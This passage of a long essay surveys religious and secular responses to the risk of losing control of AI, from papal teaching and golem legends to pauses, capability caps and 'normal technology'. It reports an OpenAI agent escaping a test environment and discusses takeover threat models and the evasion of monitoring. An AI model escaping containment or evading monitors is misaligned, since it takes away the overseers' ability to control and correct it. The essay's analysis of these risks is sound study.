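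The note also says that only people can be morally responsible. It quotes the Russian Orthodox philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy to transfer responsibility from a person to a machine. The Vatican holds that those who use AI for a task are responsible for the power they have delegated, which is its reply to the objection that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what nobody could foresee. On this view, a company that releases a system it cannot control is responsible for releasing it, even if the particular accident surprised everyone.

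Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He dated it 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. The St. Louis Review reports that he said at the launch that he had heard "very troubling voices" in the industry warn of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, and that these warnings had convinced him AI "needs to be disarmed". Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) quotes a July message in which he named "the loss of human agency in critical areas" as another motive.

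Leo XIV returned to the encyclical's main points in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address to AI researchers on 30 October. He told them that the future of AI is not predetermined, because people make it, and that people have a duty to guide, change and sometimes refuse its uses. He said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He also said that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and accountable human control. He opposed legal personhood for machines because it could leave injured people to confront a faceless entity while the humans responsible stayed out of sight.

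Competition can still produce a result that nobody chose, as in the traders' race for faster cables. Leo XIV seems to recognize this, since he called the lack of institutions perhaps the most urgent challenge. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his demand for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-sponsored the meeting.

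The Church has tried to ban weapons before. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another, on pain of excommunication. Armies kept using them, and one killed Richard I of England in 1199. In 2017 the Holy See was among the first to ratify a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Papal teaching may change what people think is acceptable, but it has had little effect on those with the strongest reasons to ignore it.

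### Evangelical and Orthodox warnings

Evangelical Protestants gave several incompatible answers in the autumn of 2026, after an Anthropic researcher warned about human extinction. *AI takeover*, a September article in the British newspaper Evangelicals Now, collected five of them. Gavin Merrifield, who runs Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that started calling for caution just as their investments looked shaky. The research scientist John Wyatt ranked the risks roughly as the Vatican does. He found talk of extinction "overblown", but thought AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of bad people.

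Russell Moore, an American evangelical theologian, drew a different conclusion from the same companies' statements. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026), he asked why no one cares that the most influential AI executives agree their systems are almost beyond human control. Merrifield's suspicion and Moore's alarm are compatible, since a company can profit from a correct warning. Neither depends on theology, and nor does a September opinion piece in The Christian Post, *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (2026), which complains that the world lacks "time for wisdom", much as Wiener feared.

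Moore's theological argument concerns what the technologists hope for. In his newsletter, *Moore to the Point*, Moore (2025) recalled that Ray Kurzweil, when asked whether God exists, answered "Not yet." Moore heard an echo of Genesis 3, where the serpent tells Eve that she will not die and will be like God. He can thus accept that AI may become enormously powerful and still reject the idea that this power would save anyone.

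David Watts, a biophysicist, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He told Evangelicals Now that the inevitability of superintelligence is a myth "based upon a materialist worldview", the view that nothing exists except matter. The connection is looser than he suggests, because a believer in souls can expect a soulless machine to design better machines, and a materialist can expect progress to stall for lack of chips. Watts also argued that robots need electricity and people do not, and that rival superintelligences would probably destroy one another. But a modern city soon runs short of clean water without electricity, and the population that lived without it before the 19th century was far smaller. People also might not be safe in a war between machines.

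Two ministers in the same article, the astrophysicist David Wilkinson and the Baptist Mike Jackson, compared AI to the Tower of Babel. In Genesis 11, people build a tower to make a name for themselves, and God stops them by confusing their language so they can no longer work together. In the story, human technology can go too far, but God is outside it and can intervene. Jackson finds hope in God's continuing plans for humanity.

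*Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), which Moore signed when he led the Southern Baptists' public policy office, had expressed that hope more firmly. It accepted that AI would far surpass many human abilities, but held that nothing people create can thwart God's plan to redeem creation. The statement therefore rejects one premise of the worst forecasts, that machines could permanently determine humanity's fate.

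Such confidence could make people careless, as it did when a congressman answered evidence of climate change by reading from Genesis. But the promise is only about how history ends. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people without contradicting it, so a Christian who is certain of the ending still has good reason to prevent a catastrophe before then.

A more literal reading treats AI as part of the end times. In *AI Has a God Problem*, a Wall Street Journal report, Higgins (2026) describes Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old pastor of a Baptist church with about 150 members in Orangeburg, South Carolina. He opened a recent sermon with the Book of Revelation and told the congregation, "AI wants to be God." In roughly fifty years of preaching, he has not met greater anxiety about anything, including war and the economy. Hutchinson accepts the forecasts of disaster but explains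 them through scripture, and he thinks AI matters because it fits a sequence of events already revealed there.

He told Higgins that the more predictions of doom people see, the more they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. But an engineer's warning about AI is evidence for a prophecy only if the prophecy specifically predicted AI, and Revelation is vague enough to fit many inventions. In the 1970s and 1980s, some American preachers found the mark of the beast in supermarket bar codes. A pastor could answer with Mark 13, where Jesus says that nobody knows the day or the hour and tells his followers to stay awake. On this reading, each crisis is a call to repent, whether or not it is the last. A pastor who preaches this way can't be proved wrong by a failed date, but also isn't predicting anything about AI.

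The Vatican also cites Revelation, specifically the verse about an image of the beast that can speak. It uses the verse to warn against worshipping a machine that appears to talk, and gives no timetable.

Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and former environmental campaigner who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, suspects that the people building AI are helping a spiritual power to take shape. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean the whole modern order of technology, markets and states, which he argues cuts people off from nature, home and God. Russell Moore's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI* (2025), an interview about the book, discusses his sense that AI is "less like a tool and more like a presence". Kingsnorth therefore takes the idea of autonomous technology literally, which Langdon Winner avoided doing.

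Competition among companies and states would produce most of what Kingsnorth describes, even if no spirit were involved. He could reply that the two explanations are compatible, because Christian teaching holds that evil powers work through greed and pride. That may be consistent, but we would then be unable to tell from the evidence whether a spirit is involved.

His advice does not depend on it. He recommends *askesis*, the self-discipline of monks, applied to technology. Some people would give up digital devices as far as they can, and others would set limits on their use and keep to them. The Old Order Amish show that a religious community can do this for generations. Around 1910 many of their congregations banned telephones from the home, and some later allowed a shared one in a shed. They have kept control over their own way of life, but refusing AI would not protect a community if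 AI built by others endangered everyone.

### The golem and the word on its forehead

Jewish writers have an older story about an artificial servant, the golem, a clay figure that a holy man brings to life with Hebrew letters or a name of God. In the Talmud, the rabbi Rava creates a man, who harms nobody, and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to him, gets no answer and easily returns him to dust.

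The golem became dangerous in later stories. In 1674 the German scholar Christoph Arnold reported one that Polish Jews told about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm. The rabbi's golem had the word *emet*, "truth", on its forehead. Erasing the first letter left *met*, "dead", and turned the golem back into clay. But the golem grew every day, until the rabbi could no longer reach its forehead. He told it to bend down and take off his boots, then erased the letter, and the clay fell and crushed him.

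This story has a point of no return, and it is clear who must act before then and how. The first deadline comes when the golem grows beyond the rabbi's unaided reach. The order about the boots gives him more time, but it works only while the golem still obeys him, and that control is what he is about to need most. The ending also illustrates how a system can grow so large that switching it off does great damage, even when the switch works.

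In the better-known version, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague takes the name of God out of his golem's mouth every Friday so that it will rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the golem runs wild until he pulls the name out. He loses control because he neglected a routine, not because the golem or the means of stopping it was faulty. Loew died in 1609, but this story about him first appeared in print in the 19th century.

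Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, told the Prague story on 17 June 1965 at the inauguration of a computer in Rehovot, Israel. He had proposed naming the computer Golem Aleph, or "Golem Number One", and its builder, Chaim Pekeris, agreed on condition that Scholem come and explain the name. In his address, *The Golem of Prague and the Golem of Rehovoth*, Scholem observed that the old golem depended on combinations of the 22 Hebrew letters, while the new one needed only the digits 0 and 1. He ended by asking the golem and its maker to "develop peacefully" and not "destroy the world".

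Norbert Wiener had used the same legend a year earlier in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He came from a Jewish family but did not write as a believer. He took up an old puzzle about how an all-powerful God could have a real contest with the Devil, his own creature. He thought human makers could have a real contest with their creations, as Samuel's checkers program had shown, so making a machine does not guarantee that a person will stay in charge of it.

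Wiener worried less that machines would rebel than that they would follow orders too literally. In *The Monkey's Paw*, a story by W. W. Jacobs, a couple wish on a magic charm for £200 and receive it as compensation after factory machinery kills their son. Wiener warned that a machine ordered to win a war might likewise sacrifice the side it was fighting for, unless its makers had defined victory to include that side's survival.

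Byron Sherwin, a Chicago rabbi, argued in *Golems Among Us* (2004) that golem stories are more than warnings. In his reading of Jewish tradition, God left the world unfinished and wants people as partners in completing it, so making a golem is not a sin in itself. The Talmud supports him, since it does not condemn Rava. But partners share responsibility for the result, which is a reason to solve the rabbi of Chelm's problem before the golem has grown.

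### Technology as ascent

A smaller group of writers welcomes the idea that humanity is heading for a great transformation. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* around 1940, but his superiors did not let him publish it, and it appeared only after his death in 1955. Teilhard argued that matter has grown more complex over time and that consciousness has risen with it. He believed that human thought now covers the planet in a layer he called the "noosphere", and that it is drawing together towards a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. In a 1947 essay, he included the first electronic computers in this development.

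Frank Tipler, an American physicist, tried to turn the Omega Point into a prediction in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He assumed that the universe would one day stop expanding and collapse. If computers performed one unit of thought in the first half of the last second, another in the next quarter-second, another in the next eighth, and so on, they would complete infinitely many before the second was over. Von Foerster's population curve also reaches infinity in a finite time. Tipler thought that the collapse would be uneven, that this would supply enough energy for the computers, and that minds with unlimited computing power would recreate everyone who had ever lived.

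The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, starts from a teaching specific to the Latter-day Saints. Their founder, Joseph Smith, said in an 1844 sermon that God was once as people are now, and that people must learn to become gods. The association holds that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for this, including the resurrection of the dead. It is independent of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which has published more cautious principles on the use of AI.

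| | What drives the ascent | What waits at the end | Can it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teilhard | Growing complexity and, above all, love | A God who already exists | Yes, if people refuse to unite |
| Tipler | Life spreading through the universe | A God that life brings about | No, because physics requires it |
| Mormon Transhumanist Association | Human effort with God's help | People who have become like God | Yes, so people must prepare for the risks |

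All three accept that a break in history is coming. Tipler alone relies on machines far cleverer than people and claims that the outcome is inevitable.

A critic of Teilhard could say that minds which merge cease to be persons, and that the totalitarian states of his time were also attempts at unity. Teilhard answered that true union "differentiates", as people become more fully themselves in a loving friendship, and he condemned the totalitarian version as an anthill. This describes a good union but gives no assurance that growing interdependence will produce one instead of the totalitarian kind. In 1962 the Vatican warned of ambiguities and serious errors in his works. Later popes spoke more warmly of him, and Francis cited him in *Laudato si'*.

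In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes the collapse Tipler predicted unlikely. He replied that living beings would reverse the expansion by annihilating matter on a vast scale. Few physicists accept this. It also changes his argument, because he originally expected life to exploit a natural collapse, not to cause one.

Lincoln Cannon, a co-founder of the Mormon association, argues that superhuman beings would probably be more compassionate than people, because beings with enormous destructive power but little compassion would probably destroy themselves. That may hold for a civilization with many members who could kill one another, but a single machine without rivals could survive without compassion. Cannon could answer that no such machine should exist, and the association does accept a duty to prepare for risks, but then people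 would have to make sure that superhuman beings are kind and could not just expect it.

Other Christians welcome AI for more modest reasons. In *Logos-Like Machines*, an article in the Catholic magazine Crisis, Primeau (2026) makes a "Christian case for AI", partly on the grounds that AI will make people talk seriously about human nature and destiny. *The price of AI's techno-religious promises*, a column in the American Protestant magazine The Christian Century, objects that pursuing the larger hopes harms the environment and workers, which would be true even if the promises were fulfilled.

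### Islam: trustees who do not set the hour

The Qur'an calls the human being a *khalifa*, or deputy, on earth. In another verse, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refuse it in fear, and the human being, "unjust and ignorant", accepts it. The Iranian philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr used this idea to criticize modern technology in *Man and Nature* (1968). He argued that a deputy has power over nature only as God's servant, and that modern people still use this power but no longer serve God.

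Nasr starts from the premise that people hold the earth in trust, whereas most secular arguments assume that humanity owns its future and may lose it to machines. On Nasr's premise, people can fail long before they lose control of any machine, because a trustee with full control can still betray the owner.

Amana Raquib, Bilal Channa, Talat Zubair and Junaid Qadir apply Islamic ethics to AI in *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (2022). They start from the objectives that jurists traditionally find behind Islamic law, which include protecting life, property and the intellect. Protecting the intellect is relevant to a gradual loss of control. If people stop reasoning for themselves because machines do it better, a Muslim jurist has grounds to object even when the machines make no mistakes.

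The Qur'an states repeatedly that only God knows when the last Hour will come. A Muslim who takes this literally must reject any attempt to calculate when history will end, and the idea that a machine could end it against God's will. One verse describes a people who have adorned the earth and "think they have power over it", until God's command comes by night or day and leaves it like a harvested field. On this view, people were never in complete control.

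Two sayings attributed to Muhammad in Muslim tradition answer the objection that trying to prevent a disaster is pointless if God alone decides the end. In one, someone who is holding a palm seedling when the Hour arrives should plant it if they can. In the other, a man asks whether he should tie up his camel or trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to do both. These sayings rule out using God's power as an excuse for not trying, though they give no guidance on how to make AI safe.

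### Buddhism: craving and care

Peter Hershock, an American philosopher and Buddhist practitioner, questions whether people should want more control. The Buddha taught that suffering comes from craving. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), Hershock argues that a society that becomes better at getting what it wants also becomes better at wanting, so it is never satisfied. Technologies built for control create new situations that seem to require more control. For example, a feed that learns what holds people's attention gives them what they click on, and may leave them less able to decide what deserves their attention.

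Hershock distinguishes tools from technologies. A person can stop using a tool, such as a hammer or a phone, but cannot opt out of a technology, which is the system of transport, work and communication that has grown up around such tools. That system shapes the lives even of people who own none of them. This explains why a society can pass a point of no return even though every user remains free to give up the tools.

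An obvious objection to Hershock's argument is that some situations require control. A patient on a ventilator needs it to work, and the pilots of the 737 MAX needed control of their aircraft, which advice about craving would not have given them. Hershock doesn't ask people to abandon useful devices, and his argument concerns what a society makes its main aim. It is stronger against systems that exploit people's wants than against a machine that might resist being switched off.

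Other Buddhist writers hope that superior minds would be kinder. Thomas Doctor, a scholar of Buddhism, wrote *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) with the biologist Michael Levin and three others. They define intelligence by care, which they describe as concern to relieve stress. In their view, each being can care about only a limited region of space and time. A bacterium responds to the sugar nearby over the next few minutes, while a person may work for descendants born after their death. A bodhisattva, who vows to reach awakening for the sake of all living beings, places no limit on that region. By this measure, minds can grow far beyond the human level, and they care about more as they grow.

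This answer accepts superhuman intelligence but rejects the premise that it could be indifferent to people. A confidence trickster is a counterexample, because he may understand his victims' distress very well and use it against them. Doctor and his colleagues could say that he lacks intelligence in their sense, but then their conclusion follows from their definition, and a machine that is merely good at reaching its goals would still be dangerous even if it didn't count as intelligent. A more useful reply is that they offer the bodhisattva's vow as a design principle. Engineers would aim for a system whose concern keeps widening, instead of giving it one fixed goal. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system or how to check that its concern is real.

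The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom proposes a similar standard in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), that a machine is excellent only if it is both ethically and technically good. He treats this as a goal for the machine's makers, so he does not have to claim that intelligence leads to kindness.

### Hindu time without a last break

In the Puranas, a large group of Hindu scriptures, the world passes through four ages lasting 1,728,000, 1,296,000, 864,000 and 432,000 years, a ratio of 4:3:2:1. Virtue declines from each age to the next. By the traditional reckoning, the last, the Kali age, began in 3102 BCE, so nearly 427,000 years of it remain. The ages get shorter, a little like the intervals in a finite-time singularity, but after the fourth the first returns, and even the destruction of the universe is followed by another creation.

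This contradicts the idea that any event could divide all of history into a before and an after. Robert Geraci studied scientists and engineers in Bangalore for *Temples of Modernity* (2018) and found that technology's place in religious life there was quite unlike its place in America. At the festival of Ayudha Puja, people bless their tools, and many now include cars and computers. The machines are part of a continuing order, and people needn't expect them to end it.

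Hindu writers disagree about the timetable. Sri Yukteswar, a Bengali guru, argued in *The Holy Science* (1894) that later scholars had misread the old figures. By his count, a full cycle lasts 24,000 years, and the Kali age ended around 1700. He believed humanity has since been rising through an age in which it learns to use electricity and other fine forces. His dates make rapid technical progress a sign of ascent, while the traditional dates place it in an age of decline.

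Sri Aurobindo, a philosopher and former independence activist, came closer to the singularity's idea of a successor to humanity. He called man "a transitional being" and expected a higher form of consciousness to follow the human mind, as mind had followed life. In *The Life Divine*, first published in instalments between 1914 and 1919, human beings themselves change, through the spiritual discipline of yoga and a power from above rather than through machines.

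Endless cycles may seem to offer little comfort to someone who could lose everything in the next ten years. A new golden age in 427,000 years would not bring back their family, language or country, so a loss can be irreversible for people even if the cosmos recovers from it. The *Bhagavad Gita* offers an answer that does not depend on how long the ages last. Before an eighteen-day war, the warrior Arjuna sees relatives on the other side and wants to lay down his bow. Krishna tells him that he has a right to his actions but not to their fruits, and must do his duty without attachment to the result.

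## What secular writers propose to do

Secular writers argue mostly about the consequences of developing AI, and they have four main proposals: welcome the singularity, give up the technologies that lead to it, keep developing AI up to an agreed limit, or treat AI like any other technology.

### Welcoming successors

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described a future in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought this no more tragic than parents being surpassed by their children. If people are valuable for their knowledge, curiosity and kindness, silicon minds could carry on these qualities.

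But children take much of their character from the people who raise them, and nothing guarantees that machines will. Moravec's later work was less reassuring. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage in which he expects robot industries to compete for matter, energy and space until people can't afford to live. He thought taxes on the robots might keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while". Moravec compared people to the South American marsupials that died out after northern mammals crossed Panama. The comparison is shaky, though his economic reasoning doesn't depend on it. Many of the marsupial-like predators had disappeared before their northern rivals came, and the opossum spread north as far as Canada.

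Joy's unease began in a hotel bar in 1998, where Ray Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that robots couldn't be conscious. If he was right, a civilization of mind children would contain nobody to enjoy what it had inherited. No existing test could settle whether robots were conscious before people handed the world over to them.

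Kurzweil hopes to avoid replacement by merging people with machines. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that such changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. They probably would, but people also get used to things that harm them. Competition is the harder problem, because a rival with no slow biological part would have an advantage over a merged mind. In chess, people working with computers could once beat the best computers playing alone, but now the human partner adds almost nothing.

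Today's accelerationists care less about succession than about speed. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start the "effective accelerationism" movement in 2022, and the investor Marc Andreessen published a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* the following year. Andreessen argued that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder".

The accelerationists' best argument is that people will die while AI that could save them is delayed. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But with 8.3 billion people alive, raising the chance of human extinction by 0.4 percentage points would cause 33 million deaths on average. Even someone who ignored future generations should accept a year's delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by that much. Accelerationists can answer that delay would not reduce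 the risk at all, and then the dispute is about what people would do with the extra time.

### Giving some technologies up

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought some technologies were too dangerous to develop. He singled out robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, which a bomb cannot do. He also expected that a small group could use these technologies to cause mass destruction, because they would require little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants.

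Bill Joy proposed "relinquishment", limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972.

The philosopher Max More replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that relinquishment was unrealistic. The usual argument is that it fails if anyone defects. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which Joy cited as a precedent, then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States could tolerate this because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Relinquishment can survive cheating if the cheat gains little, but a government that secretly built a controllable superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage.

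An agreement is also less likely to hold the more parties it has. If each party independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping it in any given year, three companies have a 46 percent chance of all keeping it for five years, and ten have only an 8 percent chance. AI is easier to police in this respect than Joy expected, because training a leading model takes a huge computing centre and chips from very few manufacturers, though better algorithms will shrink that advantage.

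In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Scientists would struggle to agree on the safety of a machine nobody has built, because they have no tested theory of superintelligence like the one engineers use to judge a bridge before anyone crosses it. The lack of such a theory is a reason for the ban, but it could also make the ban last a very long time.

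The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be wrong, and that this would be lethal. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. To support the claim that AI will not stop at the human level, they point out that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. This is little evidence for the claims about goals, on which the prediction of extinction depends.

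In September 2026 the debate reached a far larger public when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. According to Parekh's *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay* (2026), Coxon thought people might already have lost control before the end of 2027. He said only that this could happen, so a calm 2027 would not prove him wrong.

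Coxon gave up his shares in the company to leave, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, so a financial motive doesn't explain his warning, though sincerity doesn't make him right. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend), provided better support for the warning. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

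Within days Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that his father had died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He argued that not building AI would deny people such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Sam Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

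Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants one as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would use the pause to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would have the companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing. Making the pause conditional is a reasonable answer to defection, though a rival could keep negotiating for as long as the pause lasted.

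### Setting limits and going on

By October, speakers at a conference of AI executives, officials and researchers in Berkeley were suggesting a limit on how intelligent a model could be. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, pointed out that nobody could yet enforce one and that the American government opposed such restrictions.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and Altman and Brockman said the pause had put the company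 at a real competitive disadvantage. They wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

Their best argument is that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Such a machine might still stop when told to, but people would have trouble judging whether to stop it.

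A limit needs a measure, and Jakub Pachocki had suggested *perplexity* on 22 November. Before the rest of its training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that really came next, then

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the losses OpenAI measured for its models on private code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments. At a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Companies would therefore have to choose a limit without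 knowing what a model just below it could do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and described three drawbacks. First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. The index is Anthropic's overall measure of capability.

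| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but two of the others are more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

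Kaplan's second drawback is that companies can manipulate the score. One simple way is to change how the text is divided into fragments. If a model's loss is 0.2 per character, its loss per fragment is 0.8 when fragments average four characters and 1.0 when they average five, although its predictions are equally good.

Kaplan also warned that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the overall trend. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan prefers to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

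Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle but fair to the text, since a limit can't be enforced without a number.

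Any such limit can work only if the point of no return still lies ahead. Companies must still be able to hold back when they reach the limit, and somebody must still be able to stop a company that doesn't. The limit also has to come well before the point of no return, because people need time to notice a violation and respond. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is sensible, because people who can't monitor models can't tell how close they are to the point of no return.

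Anthropic has tried limiting the speed of AI development instead. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on improving AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If superintelligence were six model generations away, 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total, and 60- to 90-day waits would add 12 to 18 months.

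### Treating AI as ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the idea that AI is approaching a point of no return. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world. They argued that a technology transforms society only when organizations learn to use it, which takes decades. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

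On this view, people keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdown, even if AI systems are imperfectly aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. They opposed restricting advanced AI to a few companies because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

Economic evidence from 2026 supports them so far. American productivity is growing no faster than it did in the 1950s, and drug trials take as long as before. The incidents with OpenAI's agents support their remedies, since the company responded with ordinary security measures. But it did so only after the damage, so the incidents are poor evidence that companies will take such precautions in time.

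Other evidence from 2026 counts against them. They had expected AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, but research mathematics now looks like a large exception. They also relied on slow adoption, but an intelligence explosion would require adoption by only a handful of AI companies, which can change their methods within months. Anthropic, for example, handed most of its coding to its models in little over a year. Slow adoption elsewhere would not delay an intelligence explosion, even if hospitals took thirty years to reorganize around AI.

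In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared conclusions with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had forecast an intelligence explosion. All five agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. This makes the thesis easier to test, because they disagree mostly about when such a system will exist.

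Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about imminent superintelligence concern both the direction of change and its speed. A sceptic can accept that AI will automate much of AI research but doubt that the rest of society will change within a few years. Resilience is useful however fast change comes, but it doesn't help after a disaster from which nobody can recover. Anyone who relies on it alone is therefore assuming that such a disaster is unlikely.

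### Deciding when the edge is hidden

Someone who doesn't know which of these writers is right still has to choose. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem in 1974, in which a developer can either build on wild land now, which is irreversible, or wait and keep both options open. They showed that when better information will come later, comparing average costs and benefits makes building now look better than it is, because it ignores the value of being able to choose later, which economists call *option value*.

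Suppose a step in AI development has a 90 percent chance of a gain of 100 and a 10 percent chance of an irreversible loss of 500. Taking it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Waiting a year reduces the value by 10. If research during that year would certainly reveal whether the step was bad, people would take it only if it was good, and waiting would have an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80.

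| Situation | Step now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research always reveals a bad step | 40 | 80 |
| Research reveals half of bad steps | 40 | 55 |
| Research reveals nothing | 40 | 30 |
| Research always reveals a bad step, but people could undo it at a total cost of 20 | 88 | 80 |

When people can't undo a bad step, waiting is better in this example only if research has more than a one in five chance of revealing it.

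Biologists did something similar in 1974, when leading researchers called for a halt to certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions, which governments later relaxed as the experiments turned out safer than many had feared. The halt was short, produced information and left open whether to resume the experiments. But the field was small, its laboratories depended mostly on public money, and much less was at stake commercially than in AI.

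People can pass a point of no return before anything goes visibly wrong, so experience alone may not show them where it is. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and he wants the driver to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that he had at first described Amodei's proposal as slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. When he learned of the 14-day wait, he thought 85 would have been more accurate.

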